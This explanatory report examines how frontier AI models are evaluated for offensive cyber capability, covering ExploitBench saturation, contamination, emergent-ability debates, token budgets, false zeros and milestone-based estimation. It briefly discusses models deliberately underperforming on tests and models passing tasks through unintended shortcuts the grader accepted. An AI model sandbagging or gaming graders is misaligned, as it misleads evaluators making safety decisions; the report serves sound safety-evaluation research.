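The benchmark uses 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each one, the model receives a description of the flaw and the code change that fixed it, and has 300 turns to build an exploit. Software checks for 16 capabilities, called flags, grouped into five stages, and randomises the checks so that a model can't pass by claiming success. Lee and Brumley ran each model three times on each vulnerability and counted every flag it earned in any run.

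| Vulnerabilities, out of 41, on which the model | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| ran the flawed code | 40 | 41 | 41 |
| triggered the flaw | 5 | 27 | 37 |
| gained some control inside V8's protective sandbox | 0 | 13 | 35 |
| gained some control outside the sandbox | 0 | 2 | 21 |
| ran code of its own choosing | 0 | 0 | 18 |

Under pass-or-fail scoring, only the bottom row would count, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 would tie at zero. The intermediate stages separate them easily. But partial credit adds information only about models that don't complete every exploit. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had scored 100%, and the system card adds that it did so even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%.

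The 100% score depends partly on how OpenAI counted successes. It gave Astra five attempts at each vulnerability, pooled the flags, and awarded full marks if the model ran its own code in at least one attempt. A perfect score therefore means that Astra fully succeeded at least once in five attempts on each of the 41 vulnerabilities. That result is compatible with a success rate as low as 41% per attempt, by the method used earlier for Zero Energy and assuming that all vulnerabilities are equally hard and all attempts are independent.

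According to Epoch AI, the public ExploitBench leaderboard reports the average share of flags earned across attempts. A model that fully succeeds in one of five attempts and earns half the flags in each of the others would score 60% by averaging, compared with 100% by pooling. Results do vary between attempts. In Lee and Brumley's tests, Mythos Preview typically succeeded in two runs out of three on the vulnerabilities it fully exploited.

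OpenAI warned that contamination may have inflated the result. It gave the example of a task in which Astra failed to build a working exploit from the flaw it had been given, then succeeded by using a different V8 vulnerability recalled from its training data.

Astra remembered another weakness in the same outdated software, not the answer to the question, so this isn't contamination in the usual sense. The grader accepted any route to running code. ExploitGym, a larger benchmark of the same kind, closes this loophole by having an AI judge confirm that the model used the intended flaw. ExploitBench keeps each target at an old version of V8, and researchers keep publishing flaws that affect old versions, so its tasks may get easier over time even if nobody leaks a solution.

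### What the rebuilt version shows

Because of these concerns, OpenAI built a new version from vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training cutoff. Astra scored 39.0% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* explains in a footnote that the 300-turn limit held down Sol's score, and that Sol reached 11.5% in a run that hit fewer limits.

Astra's 61-point drop may not all be due to contamination, because OpenAI changed more than the dates. The original tests V8 on its own, whereas the new version also includes official releases of Chrome. The new version contains 20 flaws, all high-severity, and some may not allow a model to run its own code under the test's constraints. OpenAI says that 100% may therefore be out of reach, so the highest achievable score is unknown.

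The scoring also seems to differ. The 39.0% score looks like an average over attempts, since 39.0% of 20 is 7.8 and a count of vulnerabilities that Astra exploited at least once would be a whole number. The change of scoring could explain most of the drop or none of it, depending on how the successes were spread. If Astra had a 39% chance on every attempt at every vulnerability, counting the vulnerabilities it exploited at least once in five attempts would have given it about 92%. If it always succeeded on some vulnerabilities and never on the others, it would have scored 39% under either method.

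Comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol gives a rough check on whether contamination helped Astra in particular. Suppose the new version is simply harder, by the same amount for both models on the logistic scale. Sol fell from 78.5% to 11.5%, a shift of 3.3 units. Adding 3.3 units to Astra's 39.0% predicts a score of 95% on the original, or 98% using Sol's lower score of 5.5%. Astra actually scored 100%, so this estimate leaves only 2 to 5 percentage points that could come from contamination helping Astra more than Sol. The calculation is crude because it treats two differently scored tests as if they were on one scale. It also can't distinguish contamination that helped both models equally from a difference in difficulty.

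A cleaner experiment would keep the target and the scoring fixed and compare flaws disclosed shortly before a model's training cutoff with flaws disclosed shortly after. Running a much older model on both versions would be less useful. Its training data might predate all 61 flaws, which would rule out contamination, but it would probably score near zero on both.

OpenAI's figures aren't enough to determine how much of the drop is due to contamination. At least one task was certainly contaminated, but harder targets, a lower ceiling and stricter scoring probably account for a good part of the drop. Whatever the causes, the rebuilt version meets OpenAI's need because Astra's successors have room to improve on it. It also confirms that Astra's lead over Sol doesn't come only from remembering old vulnerabilities.

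### Three kinds of renewal

Evaluators can renew a benchmark by adding harder tasks, keeping new tasks private, or drawing tasks from recent events. These methods solve different problems.

Harder tasks raise the ceiling, provided that they really are harder. Irregular sorts the challenges in its FrontierCyber suite, which uses real software and hardware, into four tiers:

| Tier | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
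|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The seven Elite challenges leave room for better models, but scores in the lower tiers don't consistently fall as the labeled difficulty rises. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Either the labels reflect something other than difficulty for these models, or the results are noisy. Adding a "hard" tier to a benchmark without checking it against results might therefore just add more tasks of the same difficulty.

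Private tasks protect against leaked answers but don't extend the range of ability a benchmark can measure. SRE-Bench, for example, was designed to be free of contamination, yet Astra solved 99.2% of it within four attempts the first time OpenAI included it in a system card. OpenAI can still learn something from the single-attempt score of 88.0%, but a modestly better model would close most of the remaining gap to 100%.

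Tasks based on recent events stay uncontaminated only until a newer model's training data include those events. The vulnerabilities in OpenAI's rebuilt ExploitBench are already public, and a 2027 model may well be trained on them. Unpublished flaws also don't stay useful as test material for long, because responsible evaluators report them. Astra found two previously unknown vulnerabilities during the ExploitBench run, and OpenAI is disclosing both to the software's maintainers. Once the maintainers publish a fix, these flaws will be public too.

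Using only recent vulnerabilities also limits the benchmark's size. Three months of disclosures gave OpenAI 20 suitable vulnerabilities, about half as many as in the original benchmark. As an estimate of how Astra would do on other vulnerabilities of the same kind, its 39.0% score has a standard error of about 11 points, however many times OpenAI repeats the 20 tasks.

Regularly replacing questions also does not guarantee that a benchmark will separate the leading models. LiveBench has a near-perfect index, and LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that also adds new problems, has an index of 0.77. Fresh questions of the same difficulty remove one explanation for high scores, but equally capable models will still get equal results.

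### The loss of comparability

All three methods make it harder to compare new models with old ones. For Astra, OpenAI retired its internal capture-the-flag tasks and CVE-Bench because both were saturated. It had used these tests to decide whether earlier models had reached "High", the level below Critical. OpenAI also warns in the system card that scores from previous system cards are generally not directly comparable with the current ones. Anyone following OpenAI's cyber results over several years has to piece together scores from tests that mostly don't overlap.

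Smaller revisions cause the same problem but are harder to notice. *ExploitGym* (2026) described 898 tasks at launch, but the version OpenAI ran for Astra has 869. That version also keeps the test environment offline and stops models from installing extra software, and OpenAI removed the six-hour time limit. Each change has good reasons, such as preventing models from cheating, but Astra's 42.4% and the scores in the original paper come from different tests with the same name. ExploitBench kept the same 41 vulnerabilities, but OpenAI revised its scoring between Sol's system card and Astra's, which raised scores slightly.

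The usual remedy is to run older models on the new test, as OpenAI did with Sol. This works well for one generation. Going further back is expensive and soon becomes uninformative, and developers often withdraw old models. Sol came only one generation before Astra and already scored near zero on the rebuilt ExploitBench, and a model from 2025 would almost certainly score zero. Evaluators learn more if they run the old and new benchmarks side by side before the old one saturates, so that several models have meaningful scores on both. Scores on the original ExploitBench reached 100% so quickly that there was hardly time to do this.

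Developers of cyber tests may face this problem routinely. According to Stanford University's AI Index, quoted in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026), evaluations "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months."

### When saturation is good news

Akhtar and colleagues call saturation a neutral phenomenon rather than a failure. If a benchmark is valid, meaning that it measures the ability it claims to measure, a score near the ceiling means that models have mastered the task, which is what developers wanted. On this view, evaluators should record the result and move on.

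Scores bunched near the top don't by themselves show that models have mastered a task. A benchmark may be too small or too narrow to reveal the remaining weaknesses, and an average score can hide them. Models with the same score may differ in reliability or in how well they handle unfamiliar versions of the task. Akhtar and colleagues accept this and recommend that a benchmark's creators decide in advance when to revise or retire it.

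Whether a saturated benchmark is still useful depends on what the evaluator wants to know. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told the news site Axios that public cyber benchmarks were "totally saturated" and "useless", as Constantin reports. They are useless for Slater's purpose, which is to find out whether one strong agent is better than another, but an evaluator can still use them to check whether a model can do a particular dangerous thing at all. Astra's full score on ExploitBench is fairly strong evidence that it can turn known browser flaws into working attacks when it can see the fix, and its 39.0% score on newer flaws supports that conclusion.

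But ExploitBench covers only known flaws, and OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns unknown ones, so even a perfect score could not have shown that Astra had crossed it. OpenAI's experts had to supervise Astra as it attacked current, hardened software. Astra found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and an operating system and built working exploits for both.

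## How near-zero scores arise, and what they can hide

Graders of long tasks often give credit only for finishing, so a model can be good at nearly every part of a task and still score close to zero. If a model completes each step of a 32-step attack, such as The Last Ones, with the same probability, independently of the other steps, its chance of completing the whole attack is that probability raised to the power of 32.

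| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps | Chance that twelve runs all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 99% |
| 90% | 3% | 66% |
| 95% | 19% | 8% |
| 98% | 52% | 0.01% |
| 99% | 72% | almost 0% |

A model that improves from 80% to 90% success per step has halved its error rate, but an evaluator who makes twelve runs will probably see no successes before or after. Halving the error rate again, to reach 95% per step, raises the whole-task success rate to 19%, and at 99% per step it is 72%. A chart of completed attacks would therefore show steady progress on the steps as a flat line near zero followed by a sharp rise.

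Real attacks don't follow this calculation exactly, partly because a model can often retry. If it succeeds on 90% of tries and gets a second try at every step it fails, it has a 99% chance of completing each step. Its success rate on the whole task then rises from 3% to 72% without any gain in skill.

A single hard step has the opposite effect. A model that always completes 31 of the steps and completes the last one 2% of the time has a whole-task success rate of 2%. Its average success rate per step is 97%, which would imply a whole-task rate of 37% if all steps were equally hard. The whole-task rate can also be higher than the product of the step rates if steps succeed or fail together, for instance because they all depend on whether the model works out the network's layout.

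### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether abilities really appear suddenly as models get larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. If dangerous abilities emerge this way, a near-zero score on today's model is weak evidence that the next one will lack them.

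In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the leaps mostly come from the scoring. They apply the 32-step calculation to text. If a model gets each token (a word fragment or a digit) right with probability p, and the grader requires all L tokens to be right, the expected score is about p^L. This score stays near zero until p is high, even if p rises smoothly with model size. They concede that tokens aren't independent, but the approximation reproduces the shape of the published curves.

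"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the scoring rule could explain sudden jumps in ability, using GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits rose sharply as the models got larger, but the improvement was smooth when the same outputs were scored by how many tokens were wrong. Adding test questions showed that even the small models answered correctly more often than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice.

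Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, accepted the point about too few test results but not the one about the choice of metric. They argued that a smoother metric doesn't explain why the score people care about suddenly rises. This seems right for cyberattacks, where an intruder who completes 31 of 32 steps may gain nothing.

Other researchers found thresholds that remain when the metric changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and compared their test scores with their training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On MMLU, the models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. They found the same threshold when they measured the probability a model gave to the correct answer,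 a continuous measure. The Brier score, another continuous measure, improved before the threshold, but Du and colleagues argue that it can do so without the model getting better at the task.

Later work suggests that both camps were partly right. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models. Models of the same size differed only in their random starting point. On an addition task, the models fell into two clusters, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that hadn't. As model size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually, but the most common outcome switched abruptly from failure to success. The two clusters remained under a continuous measure of error. A developer who trains only one model at each size may therefore see a sudden jump in performance even though the probability of success rises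 gradually.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied changes within individual training runs, using models of 14 million to 410 million parameters and simple tasks, such as continuing a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability of the correct next token stayed very small, then jumped between one saved checkpoint and the next. The jump coincided with the model learning which earlier tokens to attend to. Copying those attention patterns into the earlier checkpoint recovered most of the missing performance. These models are tiny by current standards and the tasks are much simpler than an attack, so it's unclear how far the result carries over. A November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that the choice of metric explains some, but not all, of the reported leaps.

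Whether a finer metric can show an evaluator progress behind a near-zero score depends on why the model fails. If the cause is many small errors, a finer metric will show the model getting closer to success, but if the model lacks one essential skill, even a fine metric may stay flat until the model learns it.

### Budgets too small for the task

Weak elicitation also produces near-zero scores, and a small token budget is one of the easiest causes to overlook. Evaluators cap token budgets to keep tests affordable. Until late 2025, these caps had little effect on scores in cyber tests because models usually stopped making progress well before reaching them.

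AISI and Irregular tested whether that was still true. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each organisation ran models released before and during November 2025 on a subset of its private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used software that condensed the model's earlier work so the model could continue past its normal memory limit.

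Larger token budgets raised success rates for both older and newer models, but the newer ones gained more and benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than typical settings. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised success rates by roughly the same number of percentage points, so each further gain required twice as many extra tokens as the one before.

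The absolute costs were modest, at about $10 for an average AISI run and less than $60 for the most expensive. AISI acknowledges that the samples were large enough to show the trend but too small to estimate the success rates precisely, and that the design couldn't fully separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, compared how many tokens models needed for a task with how long a skilled person would take. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task took millions, and a week of work took billions. No model AISI tested completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. Under the 2.5-million-token cap AISI had used in some earlier tests, every model would presumably have scored zero on completion, however capable it was.

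Larger budgets don't help everywhere. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared the upper end of the usual budgets with much larger ones on five benchmarks outside cyber:

| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Budget tested | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
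| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains in software aren't strong evidence that budgets don't matter there, because the usual budget was already large and the researchers less than doubled it. The HealthBench result is stronger evidence, because a budget 625 times larger changed almost nothing. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems, and the gains varied a lot between models.

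Scores also depend on how many answers a model may submit. When McFadyen and colleagues let models resubmit on Humanity's Last Exam, scores rose by 9.3 points if the models got no feedback and by 25.2 if they learned whether each answer was right. Capture-the-flag tasks often give this feedback anyway, since a model can tell whether it has found the flag, but in an exam it would amount to extra help.

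Evaluators can check whether a low score is due to the token budget by plotting success against tokens used. If the curve is still rising at the cap, the score is only a lower bound. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low score well before using its full budget of 100 million tokens, so the score seems to reflect a real limit of that model in that scaffold.

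### A hard tier that left zero within months

Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes three tiers of private, self-contained tasks. The hard tier requires expert-level work, such as combining several vulnerabilities or analysing an undocumented protocol. The leading models scored near zero on this tier until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn.

Scores on the easier tiers had climbed steadily over the previous 18 months, which gave some warning. The logistic curve shows why those scores would rise first. If "near zero" meant 2%, the rise to 60% is a gain of 4.3 units of ability. On tasks three units easier, the same gain would take the score from 29% to 97%, and much of that rise would be visible while the hard tier was still close to zero. But Irregular couldn't have used the easier tiers to predict when scores on the hard tier would rise without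 an estimate of how much harder it was.

It is also unclear how much of the rise came from the models. Irregular credits better reasoning, better training data and changes to scaffolds and tools, and the points on its chart come from different models in different set-ups. It says some of the tasks had been unsolvable "under our evaluation constraints", so those constraints may partly explain some of the earlier zeros. Rerunning the mid-2025 models in the late-2025 scaffold would have shown how much the constraints contributed.

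### Other false zeros and how to check for them

A zero can have causes that have nothing to do with ability. Each calls for a different check.

| Cause | Check |
|---|---|
| The task or its grader is broken | Run a known solution through the same environment and grader |
| The answer is in the wrong format | Read failed outputs and rescore them leniently |
| The model refuses | Read transcripts, and repeat the test on a version trained not to refuse |
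| The model underperforms deliberately | Train it on similar tasks, and compare its results on equally hard tasks presented as harmless |
| The budget runs out | Count the runs that ended at the cap, then raise the cap |
| There are too few attempts | Report the highest success rate compatible with the result |

Running a known solution through the grader takes little effort and would catch problems like the unsolvable research questions that OpenAI found in its own tests. But it shows only that the grader accepts that solution, and a model may solve the task differently. Answer format can also have a surprisingly large effect on scores. Zhao and colleagues partly retrained a small language model 80 times on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. With some mixtures, one group of the resulting models scored near 0% on MMLU, far below chance, because they hadn't learned to answer in the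 multiple-choice format.

Refusals are harder to spot when a model makes a minimal attempt and stops than when it declines outright. Testing a version trained not to refuse avoids both kinds of refusal, but usually only the developer has one, and the extra training may slightly change the model's abilities.

Deliberate underperformance is the hardest cause to detect, because a transcript of it can look like an honest failure. Training the model on similar tasks, with rewards for success, makes it harder for the model to hold back, but can also teach it something new. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that this kind of training makes abilities appear in weaker models than they otherwise would. A higher score after training therefore doesn't prove that the model was hiding the ability before.

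Evaluators cannot fix every failure before reporting a result. Guidelines from the evaluation organisation METR (2024) suggest doing some basic elicitation, then sorting the remaining failures by whether more elicitation would easily fix them. A model that finds a flaw and then mistypes a command should count as much closer to success than one that never finds it. This is a sensible use of limited time, but the result depends on which failures the evaluator judges easy to fix.

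### Why a success rate of 1% matters

A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts has about a 95% chance of at least one success in 300 independent attempts. At AISI's average of $10 per run, those attempts would cost about $3,000. An attacker with that much money could therefore succeed at a task that the model would probably fail in all twelve runs of a twelve-run evaluation.

Whether 300 attempts help depends on where the 1% success rate comes from. If the model always breaks into one network in a hundred and never into the others, 300 attempts at the same network are no better than one. But an attacker who doesn't mind which network they get into would try all hundred. Failed attempts may also alert the defenders, which a test that resets the network after every run doesn't capture.

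*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies the same problem for models in public use, which evaluators test on hundreds or thousands of requests and users later send billions. Each request has its own probability pᵢ of producing an unwanted output. The chance of at least one such output across n requests is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), and much of it usually comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities. The average rate in a small test can therefore be a poor guide to the risk across billions of requests.

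### Measuring below the visible threshold

The most direct way to measure a very low success rate is to sample more answers. Hu and colleagues developed a method called PassUntil, which samples answers until r of them pass and estimates the success rate as r/K, where K is the number of samples. With up to 100,000 samples per question, they measured success rates of around 1 in 100,000. Among small models that would ordinarily have scored zero, the success rate rose steadily with model size. The researchers used these measurements to predict a 2.4-billion-parameter model's code-generation score to within 0.05% before training it.

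A low success rate can be estimated by sampling a model's answers until r of them are correct, then dividing r by the number of samples. Setting r to 1 or 2 saves computation but biases the estimates upwards. With a true rate of 1% and r = 1, the average estimate is 4.7%, because a lucky success on the first sample counts as a rate of 100%. With r = 2, the average is 1.9%. The method also doesn't work on multiple-choice questions, because correct guesses hide the model's true success rate. For cyber agents, the main obstacle is cost, since 100,000 runs at $10 each would cost $1 million for a single task.

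Jones and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by extrapolating from a small test. They measure the probability of the unwanted output for each request, fit a curve to the ten highest values, and extend it to a much larger number of requests. Their forecast of the highest probability in the larger set was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A fit to ten points is sensitive to which requests were in the test. In most of their experiments, they also read the probabilities directly from the model, which works for a specific piece of text but not for a long attack that could succeed in many ways.

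Another approach, proposed in 2024 by Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is to divide a task into milestones, start the model from a prepared state at each one, and multiply the success rates. If a task has four milestones and the model passes each 10% of the time, it completes the whole task about once in 10,000 runs. Measuring that rate directly is impractical, but a few dozen runs per milestone give a rough estimate. Partial credit in cyber ranges uses the same idea within a single run.

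*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested the milestone method on ten tasks that models could already solve some of the time, to compare its estimates with real success rates. When a run counted as a success only if the model passed every milestone in order, the estimates were accurate for nine of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, the true rate fell outside the estimate's confidence interval for seven tasks, and the method consistently underestimated it because models had found routes that skipped the milestones. The study used highly sequential tasks, which favour the method, so the error could be larger for an attack with many possible routes.

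Multiplying the rates also assumes that a failure sends the model back to the start. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much this assumption matters. With four milestones, each with a 1% chance per try, and 100 tries in total, the chance of finishing is about one in a million if every failure erases all progress. If the model keeps each milestone it has passed, it needs only four successes, and the chance rises to about 1.8%. Intruders often keep their gains, such as a stolen password, so the second figure may be closer to reality for much of an attack.

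Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues then reanalysed one of the original results. Two Gemini 1.0 models had failed all ten runs at each of four milestones, and Phuong and colleagues had put the chance of success in one complete trial below 1 in 2,700. At 97.5% confidence, the same forty failures imply that the risk that the model completes the task is below 1% for up to 185 tries if failures erase all progress, but for only 10 tries if the model keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the model would do no better in real use than it did from the prepared states, which can't be verified with this test.

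When a model fails at the same milestone every time, evaluators can give it a hint for that step. If it then finishes the rest of the task, that step was probably what held it back. But if the hint gives away the hard part, the model's success shows little about how close it was to succeeding on its own.

Phuong and colleagues tried to measure how far a model is from succeeding alone. In their expert best-of-N method, the model proposes several next actions, ranked by how likely it was to produce them, and an expert picks the first one that would make progress. If the expert picks the action in position i, the method multiplies the estimated chance of success by 1/(i(i + 1)), so picks further down the list lower the estimate more.

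Højmark and colleagues point out that the formula's factor for a step is ½ even when the model's top suggestion is good. A model that needed no help on a ten-step task would therefore get an estimated success rate of 1 in 1,024. In their tests, the estimates were always too low and had little relation to the true rates, so they don't reliably show how close a failed run came.

Fine-tuning can be used to forecast when an ability will appear, rather than to measure how rare it is now. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models on varying amounts of task data, recorded how far this shifted the point at which scores rose above chance, and extrapolated to estimate where that point would be without fine-tuning. In some cases they correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would have the ability. They tested the method on four standard language benchmarks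 for which larger models' results were already known. To forecast a model's ability to carry out a cyberattack this way, an evaluator would need a series of comparable models and enough training examples of the attack, and collecting those examples would itself create risks.

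## Spreading tasks across the stages of an attack and levels of difficulty

Evaluators who include tasks at many levels of difficulty from the start have less need to infer a model's ability from repeated failures. They also need several kinds of tasks to measure a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, because a model that writes excellent exploits may be poor at staying hidden.

An evaluator can lay out such a suite as a grid, with columns for the stages of an attack, or the skills those stages require, and rows for levels of difficulty. Each cell contains several tasks and has its own success rate.

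The logistic curve shows how far apart the rows can be. If neighbouring rows are 2 units of difficulty apart, a model whose ability falls between the easiest and hardest rows is at most 1 unit from the nearest row, so its success rate there is between 27% and 73%. With rows 4 units apart, the range widens to between 12% and 88%, which is still informative. As models improve, the easy rows reach 100% and the hard rows rise above zero, but at least one row stays in between until models saturate the hardest one.

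Each stage needs tasks at every difficulty level, because a model's ability can differ between skills. With seven stages, five difficulty levels and five tasks for each level in each stage, the suite would need 175 tasks. Most evaluators can't build that many, so they have to decide which stages matter most.

### How Google DeepMind chose its tasks

Rodriguez and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, made this choice by asking where AI would save attackers the most effort. Their framework has four steps.

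They began by collecting typical attacks. They studied more than 12,000 cases in which people had tried to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of major incidents, and picked seven attack chains that were common, harmful and likely to benefit from AI:

- phishing
- malware
- denial of service, which makes a service unavailable
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications
- SQL injection, which slips commands into a database
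- cross-site scripting, which plants code in web pages
- zero-day attacks, which use flaws unknown to the software's maker

Rodriguez and colleagues then did what they call a bottleneck analysis, which looks for stages that take attackers a lot of time, effort or expertise. They studied detailed timelines of past breaches and asked experts to estimate how demanding each stage is relative to the others. If an attack takes ten days and seven of them go into developing an exploit, a model that automates exploit development saves attackers far more time than one that automates a day of reconnaissance.

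The third step was to find tasks that test a model at the bottlenecks. Rodriguez and colleagues took 50 from the private library of Pattern Labs, a company now called Irregular. Experts sorted the tasks into four tiers, using their own judgement and comparisons with public tasks. Strawman tasks require little more than following instructions. Easy tasks involve common flaws in a new setting, and someone with limited experience can solve them. Medium tasks take several steps, and Hard tasks challenge even experienced practitioners.

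The last step is to run the tests and estimate how much a model would reduce the cost of each attack. This step is the least developed, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that quantifying attackers' costs is subjective.

The choice of attacks also has a weakness, because the 12,000 cases reflect what attackers tried with the models they had. Stages where those models were useless may be rare in the data, even if a later model would be good at them. Rodriguez and colleagues plan to keep updating the set of attacks, which would correct this after some delay.

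### What 11 out of 50 hides

The first model tested was Gemini 2.0 Flash, in early 2025. It could issue up to 30 commands per attempt and solved 11 of the 50 tasks.

| Tier | Tasks | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawman | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Easy | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| Medium | 28 | 4 | 14% |
| Hard | 12 | 1 | 8% |

The total of 22% depends heavily on how many tasks are in each tier. If the suite had contained 28 Easy tasks and 8 Medium ones, the same success rates would have produced a total of about 36%. Another model could also have scored 11 out of 50 by solving every Strawman and Easy task and just one Medium task. Gemini 2.0 Flash got the same score even though it was unreliable on beginners' tasks, because it occasionally solved hard ones.

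Rodriguez and colleagues also broke the results down by skill. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded on 40% of tasks in operational security (mostly avoiding detection), 30% in malware development, 11% in reconnaissance and 6% in vulnerability exploitation. If each task belongs to a single skill, the only counts that fit these percentages and the total are 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16.

Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the model did better at operational security because those tasks rely less on long sequences of exact commands, where it kept making simple syntax errors. This is plausible, but the operational security tasks could also have been easier. Suppose that the 15 operational security tasks included both Strawman tasks, all eight Easy ones and five Medium ones. At its average success rate in each tier, the model would solve about 45% of them, even if it were no better at operational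 security than at other skills. If the 16 exploitation tasks were all Medium or Hard, it would solve one or two. Separate breakdowns by tier and by skill can't distinguish between these explanations, so evaluators should report the success rate for each combination of tier and skill.

Four difficulty tiers and four skills make 16 cells, with only about three tasks in each. Even a whole column can be too small. One success in nine tasks is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 2% to 44%, so the results don't show whether a model is better at reconnaissance or exploitation.

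One remedy is to assume that the effects of skill and difficulty add up on the logistic scale. The evaluator then needs to estimate only seven numbers instead of 16, and every task helps to estimate both its row and its column. But this assumption would hide cases where a model does well on the easy tasks of one skill but fails the hard ones, which the grid should reveal.

### The hard tier fills up

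Google appears to have used the same 50 tasks for its later models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) focuses on the Hard tier and counts a task as solved if at least one attempt succeeds.

| Model | Hard tasks solved, out of 12 | Attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1 | 10 to 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 models | 6 | 50 to 200 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11 | 75 |

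More attempts explain some of the rise from 1 to 6. A model that solves a task 1% of the time has a 26% chance of solving it at least once in 30 attempts and an 87% chance in 200. More attempts can't explain the rise from 6 to 11, because Gemini 3 Pro had fewer attempts than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had 100, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had 200.

But Gemini 3 Pro had other advantages, including more steps per attempt, extra tools and web search, and Google DeepMind warns that the results aren't strictly comparable. The model also solved two of the 11 tasks through unintended shortcuts. Google's experts still counted them because they judged from the transcripts that the shortcuts made the tasks only slightly easier and that the model could probably have solved them as intended.

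Google had expected this tier to saturate and had commissioned harder tasks from the same supplier. Each new task is a complete attack in several stages, such as reconnaissance, exploiting a flaw, mapping the network and exploiting a second flaw. In preliminary results, Gemini 3 Pro solved none of the 13.

The two results are compatible because a model needs only one success in 75 attempts to solve a task. A model with a 10% success rate could do that on most single-skill tasks. With the same rate at each stage of a four-stage attack, it would almost certainly fail all 75 attempts. If the rate were 50% per stage, it would complete the attack about 6% of the time, and almost certainly at least once in 75 attempts. The score of zero therefore suggests that Gemini 3 Pro was still unreliable at some of the stages, or at linking them.

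Google sensibly tested the same model on the old and new tasks, which gives later evaluators a point of comparison. But the model solved 11 of the 12 old tasks and none of the 13 new ones, leaving almost nothing of intermediate difficulty. A somewhat better model could score 12 and 0, and a somewhat worse one 10 and 0. Two-stage attacks would probably have filled the gap. Average success rates on the Hard tasks would also have helped, without any extra testing.

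The two scores were still useful for Google's immediate purpose, a safety decision. The 11 solved tasks put Gemini 3 Pro above the company's alert threshold, a warning level below the critical one, and the 13 failures supported its judgement that the model had not reached the critical level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reaches the same two conclusions about the next model and reports an increase in cyber capability over Gemini 3 Pro. It gives no task counts, so readers can't tell whether the new model completed any of the end-to-end attacks or only became more reliable at the old tasks.

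### Irregular's three suites

Irregular has a suite that could fill such a gap. Its Atomic Challenges are 22 self-contained tasks of medium and hard difficulty in three domains: network attack simulation, vulnerability research and exploitation, and evasion. CyScenarioBench consists of long, multi-stage attacks based on real incidents. FrontierCyber, whose difficulty tiers were introduced earlier, gives a model an objective on real software or hardware with no planted flaws.

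Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes three levels of test. A task tests one skill, a path is a sequence of steps along one branch of an attack, and a campaign is a full attack with several possible routes. Some scenarios include simulated employees who react to deception, or meeting recordings from which the model must extract a password. The paths fall between Google's two sets of tasks, which have no intermediate level.

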